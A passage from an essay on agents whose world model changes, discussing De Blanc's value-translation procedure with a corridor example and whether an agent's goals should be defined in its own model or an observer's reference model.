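His test case is an agent in a corridor that it thinks has four cells. It can move left or right and see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. The table shows the best map from ten searches, each from a random starting point. The last column shows what would have happened if its goal had been to stand in the third cell from the left instead.

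| New cell, from the left | Matching old cell | New value if the goal was the right end | New value if the goal was the third cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 (50.3%) or 3 (49.6%) | 0 | 0.496 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The agent should therefore go to the new right end, as most people would expect. The maps work well there. Moving right from cell 4 leads to cell 5, and the translated prediction is the same, so the error is zero. The maps work less well in the middle. Moving right from cell 3 leads to cell 4, but the translated prediction gives cell 4 a probability of only 36% and cell 5 a probability of 50%. The error is −ln 0.36, or about 1.02.

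Even in this small example, it isn't always clear what the agent should do. In the old model, the right end was also the cell three steps from the left end. In the new model, these are different cells. De Blanc admits that the agent could perhaps stand one step short of the right end, though he thinks this stretches plausibility. That position would be quite plausible if the designers had chosen the original spot for its distance from a charger at the left end. The procedure can't account for their reason, because the old model doesn't record it.

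The same thing happens to an agent whose goal was the third cell. The procedure sends it to the fourth cell, which is now next to the right end, as the third used to be.

The new middle cell causes a different problem. Suppose the agent had given the old second cell a value of 1 and the old third cell −1. The new middle cell would get a value of 0.503 − 0.496 = 0.007. The corridor is symmetrical, so this tiny preference probably comes from the search and could just as easily have been negative. The search also has several local optima, which are solutions that no small change improves, so different runs can produce different maps. When the new middle cell is translated into the old model and back, it comes back as itself only 28% of the time. De Blanc's claim that this round trip nearly recovers the original information is true at the ends of the corridor.

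By design, the procedure also matches states only by how they behave, not by what they are called. De Blanc requires the map to match two models exactly if they have exactly the same structure. In the woman's old model, milk makes her grandfather happy and the attic quiet. In her new model, milk makes the cat full and the attic quiet. If that is all the models contain, the procedure will replace her wish for a happy grandfather with a wish for a full cat.

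De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and hopes others will find better ones. The method can't yet handle an agent that gets new sensors, and it takes too much computation for large models. He suggests studying how people reinterpret their own values when their picture of the world changes.

### Whose model the goal belongs to

In *Goal-directedness*, Rogers starts from goals defined on the reference model, because goals are simplest to state in terms we already use. Rogers also allows goals defined on the attributed model. A comment under the essay suggests that the goals in the agent's own model are the basic ones for explaining behaviour.

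For prediction, the comment seems right. The woman leaves out milk to please a ghost, and a reward function defined on a model without ghosts can't depend on the ghost's mood. Rogers's scheme lets the observer add preferences that exist only in the agent's model, but here the added preference would be the whole explanation of her behaviour. A goal stated in the observer's terms can also change when the agent hasn't. If the observer says the woman wants to feed the cat and then learns that the animal is a fox, the observer has to revise her goal even though she is behaving as before.

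The observer doesn't have to believe in ghosts to attribute this goal to her. The comment proposes that the agent's model and goal should fit inside the reference model, so that the observer could store them there and recover them unchanged. The reference model would then contain a woman who believes in a ghost, but no ghost. More than one goal may still meet this condition. For example, we could describe a thermostat's goal as controlling the temperature of a room or of the whole house.

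To judge success, however, the observer needs the reference model. According to the man's own model, he has a gin and tonic until he tastes the petrol. If that counted as success, any agent could succeed by being thoroughly deceived, which is not what people want. The observer therefore has to translate the goal into the reference model, which is easy for the man's goal of drinking gin but not for the woman's goal of pleasing her grandfather's ghost. We could say that she has failed to make her grandfather happy, but nothing else she could have done would have worked better. Everitt and colleagues' formula gives no score in such cases.

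When a man reaches for petrol that he believes is gin, a helper needs the man's model to learn that he wants gin, and the reference model to find some. A helper who used only the man's model would pass him the petrol, and one who knew only that he was reaching for petrol might fetch him more of it.

There may be no such translation for the woman's goal, and a helper who decides that she really wants a well-fed cat is choosing a new goal for her. Telling her about the cat lets her choose for herself, though we may not be able to predict what she will choose. Williams points out that deliberation can remove desires that depend on false beliefs, and that imagination can create new desires. He thinks there is no fixed boundary between reasoning one's way to a new aim and being inspired or converted to it. The woman might keep feeding the cat or take flowers to her grandfather's grave instead,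 and either would be a reasonable way to revise her goal.
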